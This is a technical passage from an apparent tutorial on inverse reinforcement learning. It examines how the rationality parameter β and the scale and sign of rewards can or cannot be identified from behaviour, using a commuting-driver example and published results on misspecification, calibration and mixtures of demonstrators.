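$$\beta=2\log\frac{2(1+m)}{m},$$

which is above 1.39 for every $m$. The guarantee is real, but look at what it does to the estimate. A driver who circles the block 50 times on average gets β = 1.43, and one who circles 500 times gets 1.39. Now let the map include a third way round at the same cost. The limit rises to 2 log 3 = 2.20, and the driver who circles 50 times gets β = 2.24 for exactly the same behaviour. (This takes the cost of 0.5 as given; if the cost is also unknown, only its product with β matters.) Her estimated reliability has a minimum which comes from the street plan.

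Software may hide the problem because a truncated sum is always finite. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues replaces the infinite horizon with a large fixed one, and the limited class of routes in their taxi study also restricts cycles. At β = 1, the model predicts an average of 15.7 loops if we allow the driver at most 20, and 95.3 if we allow 100, so the prediction depends mostly on the cut-off.

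Transport researchers have a model of the same form, the recursive logit, which treats a traveller's path as a series of choices at junctions. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes the task as an inverse shortest-path problem with noisy data, which is IRL under another name. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to list the candidate paths in advance, because the recursion covers them all. That includes paths that go round in circles. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) notes that in a network without directed cycles the recursion ends after a finite number of steps back from the destination, so the values always exist. In a network with cycles one has to solve the equations all at once. After the substitution $z=\exp(\beta V)$, they are linear, and for the driver they reduce to

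$$z=1+2e^{-0.5\beta}z.$$

At β = 1, the linear system has the solution z = −4.69. No value $V$ corresponds to it, because an exponential can't be negative. A program that solves the system without checking the sign will return a number even when the model doesn't exist.

Estimation procedures can also produce spurious answers in a second way. The 2025 paper studies a method that replaces each equation for $V$ with an inequality, which makes optimisation easier, with the aim that the inequalities will hold as equations at the best fit. In its example, the network contains a junction that travellers can't reach from the starting point, so the optimiser can set that junction's value arbitrarily high. The resulting parameters and values may not belong to any recursive logit model, and the paper needs an explicit assumption to exclude such cases. On convergence, *Constrained Recursive Logit for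 Route Choice Analysis* (2025) cites Mai and Frejinger's paper on undiscounted recursive models, along with work on discounted versions and on road attributes that travellers like.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Loops make the normaliser infinite by supplying too many trajectories, and very large rewards can do the same if they aren't rare enough. When there are too many options to list, we can describe them by a base distribution, which gives the chance of each reward when an option is picked blindly. The normaliser is then the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over that distribution. For normally distributed rewards it is finite at every β, which is why Piray's formula for noisy payouts works. Now suppose that the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1. The average reward is only 2, but the exponential grows faster than any power of $x$ shrinks, so the average of $\exp(\beta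 r)$ is infinite for every β above zero. Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed. We can't fix the problem by subtracting the maximum reward, because there isn't one, or by switching to potentials, because the weights must still have a finite sum.

Capping rewards makes the sum finite again. If every reward above 10 counts as 10, a blind choice reaches the cap 1% of the time, while at β = 1 the exponentiated-return model predicts that the demonstrator reaches it 75% of the time. With a cap of 20, these figures become 0.25% and 89%. Raising the cap therefore makes the best outcomes rarer, yet the model predicts that the demonstrator finds them more often. The cap was only a convention in the three-route example, but here it largely determines the model's predictions.

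The same failure appears if one starts from the objective. Piray remarks that treating control as inference penalises policies for diverging from a prior policy. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The demonstrator maximises average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. With the tail above, a blind choice yields a reward over a million with probability one in a trillion. If the demonstrator raises that probability to one in ten thousand and leaves the rest alone, her average reward goes from 2 to more than 100, while the divergence is only 0.0017. By going further out in the tail, she can make her average reward as large as she likes and keep the divergence as close to zero as she likes. So the objective has no maximum, even when β is tiny and behaviour should be nearly random.

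A sigmoid keeps the average finite because it never exceeds 1, but it makes the demonstrator choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 1,000 with almost equal probability. The analyst can instead assume diminishing returns, so that she values the logarithm of the payoff. Her weight for an option is then $x^{\beta}$, and with the $1/x^2$ tail its average is finite only if β is below 2. The model therefore exists only below a certain precision, whereas for the driver circling her block it existed only above one.

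## Can the size of a reward be told apart from the demonstrator's rationality?

The minimum β of 1.39 for the driver circling her block is based on a reward of −0.5 per loop. If the reward were −1, the minimum would be 0.69, because her predicted trips depend only on the product of β and the reward. In all three models of a demonstrator, doubling a person's rewards and halving her β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of observations can separate the scale of her rewards from β.

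### Why only the product matters

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ and dividing β by $k$ leaves every trajectory's weight and the normaliser unchanged in the exponentiated-return model, because the new exponent is $(\beta/k)\cdot kR(\tau)=\beta R(\tau)$.

For an MCE demonstrator, the replacement multiplies the whole objective by $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t k\,r_t+\tfrac{k}{\beta}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]=k\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\tfrac{1}{\beta}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

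Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises it, and the MCE policy is unique, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as before.

For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, multiplying the rewards by $k>0$ multiplies every policy's expected return by $k$. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, and $Q^{*}$ becomes $kQ^{*}$. Dividing $\beta$ by $k$ cancels this change, since $(\beta/k)\cdot kQ^{*}=\beta Q^{*}$.

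For the three routes home, returns of −1, −2 and −4 with β = 2 give the exponents −2, −4 and −8. Returns of −2, −4 and −8 with β = 1 give the same exponents. In both cases the driver takes the bridge on 88% of trips, the main road on 12% and the ring road on 0.2%. The second driver dislikes every route twice as much as the first, but her choices are half as sensitive to differences in return. The analyst can recover the gaps in $\beta R$, since the logarithm of the odds of 88 to 12 is 2. The bridge is therefore two temperatures better than the main road, where one temperature is the difference in return that makes her pick the better option 2.7 times as often as the worse one.

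### What a known β would give

If the analyst knows the true β, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward function exactly up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Skalse and Abate prove this for Boltzmann-rational policies in Theorem 45 and for MCE policies in Theorem 46.

Potential shaping attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

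$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. The demonstrator collects a bonus on entering a place and pays it back on leaving. Say the bridge route has two stretches, one to the riverbank at −0.4 and one over the water at −0.6. With a potential of 5 at the riverbank and no discounting, the stretches become +4.6 and −5.6. The return is still −1. A driver who loves the riverbank and dreads the bridge therefore behaves exactly like one who mildly dislikes both stretches. With discounting the proof is just as short: shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount $\Phi(s)$, and a softmax ignores a constant that all its options share.

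Redistribution over next states applies when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the main road flows freely half the time, for a reward of −1, and jams half the time, for −3. The average reward is −2, as it would be with rewards of +10 and −14. Both models average the reward over outcomes before exponentiating, so we can't tell from the driver's choices which pair is hers.

While the environment stays the same, this ambiguity does no harm, because the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. That ranking is no longer guaranteed when the environment changes. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 75%, the first pair of rewards averages −2.5 and the second −8. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 after any change in the transition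 probabilities, however small. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

When β is unknown, the analyst also can't determine the scale of the reward. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, and it may not matter for one person alone, since preferences have no natural unit anyway. But it prevents comparisons between people. For example, a town council can't use the fitted rewards to weigh one resident's dislike of a detour against another's, because the resident with the larger numbers may simply be more consistent.

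### The length of the weight vector

Most programs avoid the question by setting β to 1. This expresses all the demonstrator's rewards in units of the temperature, without assuming anything about how reliable she is.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and tolls, the fitted weight vector is the true weight vector multiplied by β, an inverse temperature. The fitted vector's direction gives the trade-offs between features, and its length is β if we set the true vector's length to 1. If two drivers' fitted vectors point the same way, the drivers have the same trade-offs, and the one with the longer vector is either more precise or cares more about everything.

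The length has no finite value when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. Let the driver take the bridge on all 100 observed trips, and suppose the analyst knows the returns up to a common multiplier $w$. The log-likelihood of her trips is

$$-100\,\log\big(1+e^{-w}+e^{-3w}\big),$$

which rises towards zero as $w$ grows and never reaches it, so the fitting program keeps increasing $w$. The maximum-entropy derivation has the same trouble: her average return is −1, the best available, and no finite β produces it. With a whole vector of weights, this happens whenever some direction makes every demonstrated choice strictly better than its alternatives. Making the vector longer in that direction always improves the fit.

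In practice a regulariser, usually a penalty on long vectors, stops the growth. With a penalty of $\tfrac12 w^2$, the best $w$ for the driver is 3.4. A penalty ten times weaker gives 5.2 and one ten times stronger gives 1.7. With the original penalty, observing 1,000 identical trips instead of 100 also gives 5.2. So the analyst's estimate of how much she cares, or how reliable she is, depends on the penalty and the size of the data set. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action the demonstrator never takes as one she takes with a low probability. How low depends on the algorithm's design, and this determines the length of the estimated vector.

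### The same problem in economics

Economists who study choices between separate options, such as brands or ways of getting to work, have long known this problem. In their version the person always picks the option with the highest utility, but part of that utility is invisible to the analyst:

$$U_i=R_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i.$$

If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability that option $i$ has the highest noisy reward is proportional to $\exp(R_i/\sigma)$. So β is 1/σ, and we can infer only the ratio of reward to noise from choices. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* sets the scale by fixing the variance of the noise at π²/6, which makes β = 1.

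In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described how to compare tastes across two data sets whose scales may differ. Suppose one group of commuters has fitted weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per euro of toll, and another has −0.4 and −1. Both of the second group's weights are twice the first's, so a difference in scale alone could explain them, and the groups' tastes need not differ. If the second group's weights were −0.4 and −0.5, no single ratio of scales could explain both, and the tastes would differ. Swait and Louviere therefore estimate the relative scale first and then test for differences in taste.

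The economists' reading also casts doubt on the word "rationality". A driver who checks the traffic report every morning may have a good reason each time she switches routes. An analyst without the reports will see scatter and estimate a low β. If he adds the reports to his features, his estimate of her β goes up, although she hasn't changed. Other theories treat the temperature as a measure of how hard it is for the person to get information. All of these explanations fit the same exponential, so a fitted β measures how well this analyst's features predict her choices, and her reliability is only one of the things that affect it.

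### Turning the reward upside down

So far $k$ has been positive, but the whole-trajectory formula also allows $k = -1$. If the driver has returns of +1, +2 and +4 and a β of −2, the exponents are again −2, −4 and −8, and the shares are again 88%, 12% and 0.2%. This driver likes the ring road best and the bridge least, yet she takes the bridge on 88% of days. The MCE formulas also allow a negative $k$, because the soft values change sign along with the rewards.

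In the Boltzmann-rational model, reversing the signs of both the reward and β leaves behaviour unchanged for a single decision, but not in general. In the earlier example with a fork on the trunk road, the driver took the bridge 73% of the time at β = 1. With both signs reversed, she values the trunk road at +4 because she expects to choose the ring road once she gets there. Her negative β then makes her avoid the trunk road, and she takes the bridge 95% of the time. To recover the original behaviour, we have to reverse the whole planning procedure, so that she first negates her reward and then plans normally with the result.

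Analysts rule all this out by requiring β to be positive, which is reasonable but can't be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether any weaker requirement would be enough. They define a planner as any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, and the exponentiated-return model is a planner with one adjustable number, β. A person is then modelled as a pair $(p,R)$ of planner and reward, and an observer who knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi$.

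If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function is compatible with the demonstrator's policy π, because some planner outputs π whatever reward it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does for a person whose reward it can't identify, some candidate reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

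### Does simplicity choose?

An obvious reply is that ignoring one's own wishes is a silly explanation, and that a preference for simple explanations should remove it. Occam's razor usually rescues learning from results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing, and argue that it doesn't help here. They have three absurd pairs in mind. For a driver who always takes the bridge, they are:

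- she wants nothing, and her planner outputs "bridge" whatever the reward;
- she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it is she does, and takes the highest immediate reward each time;
- she gets −1 for doing whatever it is she does, and takes the lowest immediate reward each time.

All three absurd pairs are within a small constant of the minimum complexity. Running the planner of the simplest pair that fits her on that pair's reward gives her policy. This takes only a very short instruction, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair. Each absurd pair comes from the policy by another short instruction. For the reversed reward the argument is even shorter, since flipping two signs turns any pair $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$.

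This result requires a programming language in which those instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the true pair as the single character "0". They call a language reasonable if the basic operations can each be described in a program of length at most some small $c$, and most people would accept that ordinary programming languages qualify.

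For the absurd pairs to rank clearly above the sensible pair, the one people would endorse as the demonstrator's real wishes and biases, the sensible pair must also be considerably more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a sensible pair must contain the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. They also note that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and within one person from day to day, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wishes from biases in several thousand years of trying.

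In their published reports, the anonymous NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper disagreed about how much it established. One objected that the paper didn't justify its strong complexity assumption, and that the constant might be large, which would make "among the simplest" a weak statement. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the score, but still thought that the result that doesn't involve simplicity added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Another complained that the paper contained no evidence from people, and remarked that existing regularised methods perform well enough even though they aren't guaranteed to recover the true reward. That remark is fair if the aim is to copy skilled behaviour, but not if it is to learn what the person values.

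Even a small constant can matter, because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit of program. If the reversed pair needs ten more bits than the sensible one, it starts out about 1,000 times less likely, although a programmer would call the two programs about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are close in length, but not which is shorter. Nobody has given a reason why the sensible pair should be shorter in every reasonable language, and if a prior favours it because of how a language writes minus signs, that preference isn't evidence about the driver.

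Measures of simplicity that also count running time don't change the result, according to an appendix to the paper. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but other absurd pairs that divide the complexity between the two should remain.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the paper, observes that when two scientific theories predict exactly the same data, their relative probability never changes and is irrelevant in practice, because either theory can be used for prediction. With the driver's reward, the relative probability is irrelevant only while the analyst is predicting. A navigation service that acts on $R$ will send her over the bridge, and one that acts on $-R$ will send her round the ring road.

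Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions whenever they judge one another's motives, and they often agree. One possible source of these assumptions is how a person decides, in addition to what she decides. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If we could see that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. This only works if we know what each part of her reasoning represents, and nobody has such a mapping for a human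 brain.

Another option is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but found significant practical challenges, according to Skalse and Abate.

### A known reward, or money

To fix the scale, the analyst needs a fact from outside the behaviour he is explaining. He might give the driver a second task with payoffs he controls, such as a game where one button earns a point more than the other. If she presses the better button 88% of the time, her β for points is 2. If her β is the same on the road, he can divide the fitted exponents −2, −4 and −8 by 2 to get returns of −1, −2 and −4. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues have tested a calibration step like this.

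A button game played for points measures the demonstrator's β multiplied by the value she places on a point, not β alone. Someone bored by the game would press the buttons carelessly and get a low number. Dividing the rewards inferred from her behavior on the road by this number still gives correct answers in points, provided her β is the same in both settings. That assumption is doubtful, since she may not be as careful with a button as on a familiar road.

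Money works in the same way without a second task, if some of the options have a price. With fitted weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per euro, one minute is worth 0.40 euros, or 24 euros an hour. The unknown β cancels in this ratio because it multiplies both weights. Measuring reward in euros gives a β of 0.5 per euro, so an option worth two euros more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Comparing two people this way assumes that a euro matters equally to both, which is unlikely for a student and a surgeon.

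Either device also determines the sign, provided the person prefers more points or more money. That assumption fails if Alice is interested in Bob.

### Several demonstrators with one reward

If several people share a reward, their fitted exponents can differ only because their values of β differ. Suppose one driver takes the bridge 2.7 times as often as the main road, and another takes it 7.4 times as often. The gaps in $\beta R$ between the two routes are 1 and 2, so the second driver's β is twice the first's, whatever the reward is. Their choices determine this ratio but not the common scale, so we can't tell whether both drivers care a lot or both are precise.

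Demonstrators must share the size of the reward as well as its trade-offs. Otherwise, drivers who make the same trade-offs but differ in how much the differences between routes matter to them will appear to differ in reliability. IRLEED (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) estimates a shared reward together with a precision for each known demonstrator and individual deviations from that reward.

### Fixing the length by convention

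The remaining device is to declare how large the reward is. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do this for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players respond to each other's mixture of actions with a softmax at the same unknown temperature, and the resulting balance is called a quantal response equilibrium. The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. Taking logarithms of the softmax turns the whole problem into linear equations,

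$$y=\beta X\theta,$$

where $y$ lists how much more often each player uses each action than a reference action, as a logarithm, and $X$ holds the matching differences in features, averaged over what the opponent does. Ordinary least squares recovers the product βθ. If θ has length 1 by assumption, the length of the estimate is β and its direction is θ.

Virk and colleagues prove that this identifies both quantities if and only if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent and the players do not choose uniformly at random. Linear independence ensures that any change in the weights changes at least one payoff comparison. Uniform play prevents identification because it could result from either an infinite temperature or a reward of zero.

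The method was tested on simulated games with ten actions per player, five features, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observed plays, and the results were averaged over 50 trials.

| What the method is told | Error in the reward weights |
|---|---|
| Length of the weights (1, correct) | 0.124 |
| Temperature 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature 4 | 1.045 |

Halving the assumed temperature halves the length of the estimated weights. Since the true length is 1, that alone gives an error of 0.5, and doubling the temperature gives an error of 1. Almost all of the error in the last two rows is therefore in the length, and the trade-offs are about as accurate as in the rows above. The first row has a low error because the method was given the true length, just as its rival in the second row was given the true temperature. Neither number can be determined from behaviour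 alone. When Virk and colleagues gave their method a length up to ten times too large or too small, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the direction of the weights stayed accurate.

So a normalised β depends on the normalisation convention, and it can mislead when people differ in how much they care about the outcome. For example, the driver has returns of −1, −2 and −4, a neighbour has −1, −1.5 and −2.5, and both have β = 2. The neighbour's gaps are half as large. An analyst who rescales both sets of gaps to the same overall size will report that the neighbour is half as reliable as the driver, even though she is equally careful and only cares less about the outcome.

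### Mixtures of rewards and temperatures

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, combine a normalised reward with many demonstrators whose groups are unknown. They assume $K$ rewards and $H$ temperatures. Each trajectory comes from one reward paired with one temperature, and any pairing is possible. Each reward function must have a weighted average of zero over the actions in each state, which removes potential shaping, and an overall length of 1, which removes the scale.

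Their identification theorem assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the features, and that every state is reachable from every other. Trajectories of at least $2KH|S|-1$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states, then determine the number of rewards and temperatures, their values and how common each pairing is, up to their order. At that length, no mixture of $KH$ rewards with a single common temperature can produce the same trajectory distribution as a mixture with several temperatures, as long as every pairing occurs.

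Zhu and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of 80 cells. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters selected the right numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of 50 runs, depending on the setting. When the data came from two rewards and two temperatures, the right model's loss on new trajectories was about 0.002 per action lower than that of a model with four rewards and one temperature. Over 1,000 steps, this difference makes a typical trajectory almost nine times as probable under the right model. Short trajectories were much less informative. When each had ten steps, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to assign a trajectory to its group.

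They then applied the method to GPS tracks of white storks on their autumn migration, 140 tracks from 79 birds. The criterion selected four rewards and three temperatures, 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05. The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, which is strong evidence against it. The evidence for exactly four rewards is weak, because a model with three rewards and three temperatures came within 1.75 points. The tracks are also far shorter than the theorem assumes, averaging about 74 daily steps when the bound for their map of 7,893 cells is roughly 189,000. That bound is sufficient and may be much larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee these estimates.

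Several of the twelve pairings of reward and temperature contain almost no tracks. All six tracks that the method assigned to the fourth reward, a long flight south, have the highest temperature, so temperatures can't be compared within that group. Birds with a weaker preference for the south would look the same, because the method gives every reward the same length.

Within the first three groups, birds with higher temperatures flew less direct paths. After adjusting for age, sex, year and reward group, Zhu and colleagues also found that these birds tended to be further ahead on the route than others on the same dates. An earlier study by Flack and colleagues of a flock of 27 young storks suggests a reason. The birds in front circled more irregularly while they searched for rising air, and the followers used their movements to find it. If that explains the pattern here, the birds with the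 highest temperatures are exploring usefully, and they look noisy because the reward features cover only a bird's location and whether it stays put.

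## What goes wrong when the temperature is set wrongly?

If the driver's β is 2 but the analyst assumes it is 1, every return the analyst infers will be twice as large as it should be. The bridge still comes out best and the ring road worst, and the main road still lies a third of the way between them. The mistake therefore doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to recommend a route.

### When a wrong β is harmless

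Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means for a mistake about the demonstrator to be harmless. The demonstrator turns her true reward $R^{*}$ into behaviour by some rule $g$. The analyst believes that the rule is $f$, so with unlimited data he settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

$$f(R_H)=g(R^{*}).$$

His model is robust to the mistake if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^{*}$. Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a strict sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

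Theorem 57 in Skalse and Abate's 2024 article shows that an analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with any fixed positive β gets the whole ranking right if and only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with some positive β. The demonstrator's β may even depend on her reward function, so people with strong feelings about traffic may be more careful than people without. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, but no other mistake about the demonstrator is harmless in this strict sense. Theorem 59 gives the same result for the MCE model. If the analyst instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, no mistake is harmless.

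Any reasonable model of noisy behaviour has to depend on the size of the reward. If a model's predictions changed smoothly with the reward but did not depend on its size, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the predicted policy unchanged, so every reward would produce the same policy as a reward of zero. Skalse and Abate prove this as Proposition 61.

The guarantee holds only with unlimited data, in the environment where the analyst observed the demonstrator, and if whoever uses the inferred reward maximises it. Suppose an automated chauffeur tries to imitate its owner by choosing routes with a softmax at β = 1 over the inferred returns. The owner's true β is 2, but the analyst assumed 4 and so inferred returns of −0.5, −1 and −2 for the three routes. The chauffeur then takes the ring road on 12% of days, although the owner takes it on 0.2%. A chauffeur that maximised the same returns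 would always take the bridge.

### Noise that differs from place to place

An analyst can make a much wider range of mistakes and still recover the best policy than she can and still recover the ranking. By Theorem 56, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best action most often in every state, even if the demonstrator's errors don't follow an exponential. This is reassuring for an engineer who wants a machine to perform a task better than its demonstrator.

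MCE demonstrators can violate the condition. Suppose the driver chooses between the bridge, with a return of −1, and a trunk road that leads to three country roads, each with a return of −1.5. An MCE driver with β = 1 gives the trunk road a soft value of −1.5 + log 3 = −0.40, because she values having three options, and takes it 65% of the time. An analyst who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will wrongly conclude that the trunk road is better than the bridge. When β is above 2.2, the bonus for having more options is too small to cause this error.

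A driver whose β differs between junctions satisfies the condition of Theorem 56 but not that of Theorem 57. Suppose her route home has two junctions, and she reaches the second whichever way she turns at the first. At the first junction, which she knows well, the wrong turn lowers her return by 1 and her β is 2. At the second, in heavy traffic, the wrong turn lowers her return by 2 and her β is 0.5.

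| | Cost of the wrong turn | Her β | How often she turns correctly | Cost inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet junction | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Busy junction | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

The analyst identifies the correct turn at both junctions, so he gets the best policy. But he believes that a mistake at the quiet junction is twice as bad as one at the busy junction, when the reverse is true. If he can put up only one sign, he will put it at the wrong junction. His errors get worse the more the demonstrator's difficulty in choosing varies from place to place, because he assumes that little is at stake wherever she finds it hard to choose well.

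### Short records and overconfidence

With unlimited data a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, but with little data it also changes how much weight the analyst gives each observation. Suppose a driver prefers the bridge to the main road by 1, and the analyst initially thinks it equally likely that she prefers the main road by 1. Her β is 0.5, so she takes the bridge 62% of the time, but in 28% of working weeks she takes the main road on at least three days out of five. After a week with three main-road days and two bridge days, the analyst's odds that she prefers the main road are $e^{\hat\beta}$ to 1, where $\hat\beta$ is the β he assumes. He puts the probability at 62% if he assumes the correct 0.5, and at 98% if he assumes 4. More weeks of observation would correct him in either case, but if he assumed 4 he may already have acted on the wrong conclusion.

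Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They argue that the robot should estimate β from data separately for each kind, whereas most earlier work had used 1 or some other fixed value for all of them. They advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available, and support this advice with three propositions.

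Proposition 3 is the most important. If the person makes a suboptimal choice $c_h$ when $c^{*}$ was better, the probability of that choice under the true reward $r^{*}$ is at most

$$\exp\big(\hat\beta\,(r^{*}(c_h)-r^{*}(c^{*}))\big).$$

The difference in the bracket is negative, so the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as $\hat\beta$ rises. If the driver takes the ring road once, that trip has a probability of 3.5% under the true returns at $\hat\beta=1$ and 0.0006% at $\hat\beta=4$. A single slip is then enough to make the analyst practically certain that the driver's true reward is wrong.

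According to Proposition 2, the robot becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ increases. At $\hat\beta=0$, the robot learns nothing from a choice and keeps its prior belief. As $\hat\beta$ goes to infinity, it eliminates every reward under which the observed choice wasn't the best available. The proof compares these two extremes. This confidence is harmful unless the person never errs.

Proposition 1 is too strong as a general claim. It is meant to show that a low $\hat\beta$ is safe even when the person is perfect, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate at any $\hat\beta$. But the proof drops the normaliser, which depends on the reward. As with the driver who took the bridge on all 100 trips, larger returns always fit a perfect chooser better than the true ones. A weaker claim does hold and still supports a low $\hat\beta$. Under the true reward, a perfect person's choice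 is always the most probable option, so her choices can never be strong evidence against that reward. A low $\hat\beta$ slows the robot's learning, while a high one can lead it to a confident mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person navigating small grids in which the reward depended on the colours of the cells. She could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop the robot partway along a path. To estimate β, they gave her four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then collected five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and used them to update a belief over 1,000 candidate rewards. Because the candidates were fixed in advance, the robot couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. They measured regret, the share of true reward that the robot loses by optimising its average estimate of the reward.

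They compared a default $\hat\beta$ of 1 with the fitted value and with the true value (the "oracle"). When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the oracle. When she was more precise than the default assumed, the default did little harm, which matches the argument about guessing low. But the robot that fitted β received 20 pieces of calibration feedback to interpret five, so the comparison is better evidence that knowing β helps than that β can be learned from little feedback.

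The robot's estimate of β also affects which questions it asks. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so it reveals more than a comparison between two paths if the person is precise. A noisy person mostly demonstrates paths that reveal little, but the robot can choose a pair of paths for which even a noisy answer is informative. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. For this person, using the right values to choose the questions mattered a great deal. When the default β was too high for all three types of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more.

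### Biases in place of noise

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a fitted β helps when the person's errors aren't random. They simulated a person who chose with a β of 1 relative to distorted values, and they could adjust the strength of each distortion. A default β of 1 therefore has the right amount of noise but misrepresents how she plans.

- Myopia: the person discounts future rewards more heavily than she should.
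- Extremal bias: she cares about the most intense moment of a path at the expense of the rest. The value of a state becomes the larger of the present reward $r$ and a mixture $(1-\alpha)r+\alpha V$ of the present reward and the value of what follows. At α close to 1 she seeks the single best moment.
- Optimism or pessimism: she overestimates or underestimates the chance of good outcomes. Her believed probability of each next state is the true probability times $\exp(\tau(r+\gamma V))$, rescaled to sum to one, with positive τ for optimism.

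For demonstrations, the fitted β gave lower regret than the default under myopia and extremal bias. It gave no improvement under optimism, where regret rose with both the fitted and the default β as τ moved away from zero. Even where fitting helped, regret was often much higher than that of an oracle that knew the exact form of the bias.

Two further measurements help to explain the difference. Under myopia, the best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward function, so a β learned from known rewards carried over to an unknown one. Under optimism, the best-fitting β varied much more. When optimism or pessimism was strong (τ = ±40), no candidate reward combined with softmax noise came close to reproducing the person's behaviour, because noise in her actions cannot imitate the effect of false beliefs about what would happen.

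A good fit doesn't guarantee accurate reward inference either. With a discount factor of 0.1, the model fitted the myopic person's behaviour almost perfectly and the best β barely changed across rewards, yet the robot using the fitted β did worse than the oracle. All the candidate rewards explained her behaviour about equally well, so it couldn't be used to tell which one was hers. Checking only whether the model predicted her actions would not have revealed the problem.

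The evidence from real people comes from seven participants aged 21 to 58. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions on the same kind of grid. The demonstration controls were slippery, to make demonstrating harder than comparing. For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the data from the other four. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose its own questions.

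This small study tested the method where it should work best. The participants were pursuing rewards that the researchers had given them, so the researchers knew the true rewards and could measure β. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration assumes researchers can get a person to adopt a given reward function. They also warn against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, especially where safety is at stake.

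### Several demonstrators with fixed temperatures

Combining good and bad demonstrations by giving each demonstrator a separate β can fail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (May 2026) analyse a method that assumes MCE demonstrators with a shared reward, sets each one's β in advance from a declared level of skill, and then finds the reward with the highest likelihood. They show that this method can remain wrong by a constant amount even when the data include a nearly perfect demonstrator and the declared skill levels are correct (Proposition 3.9).

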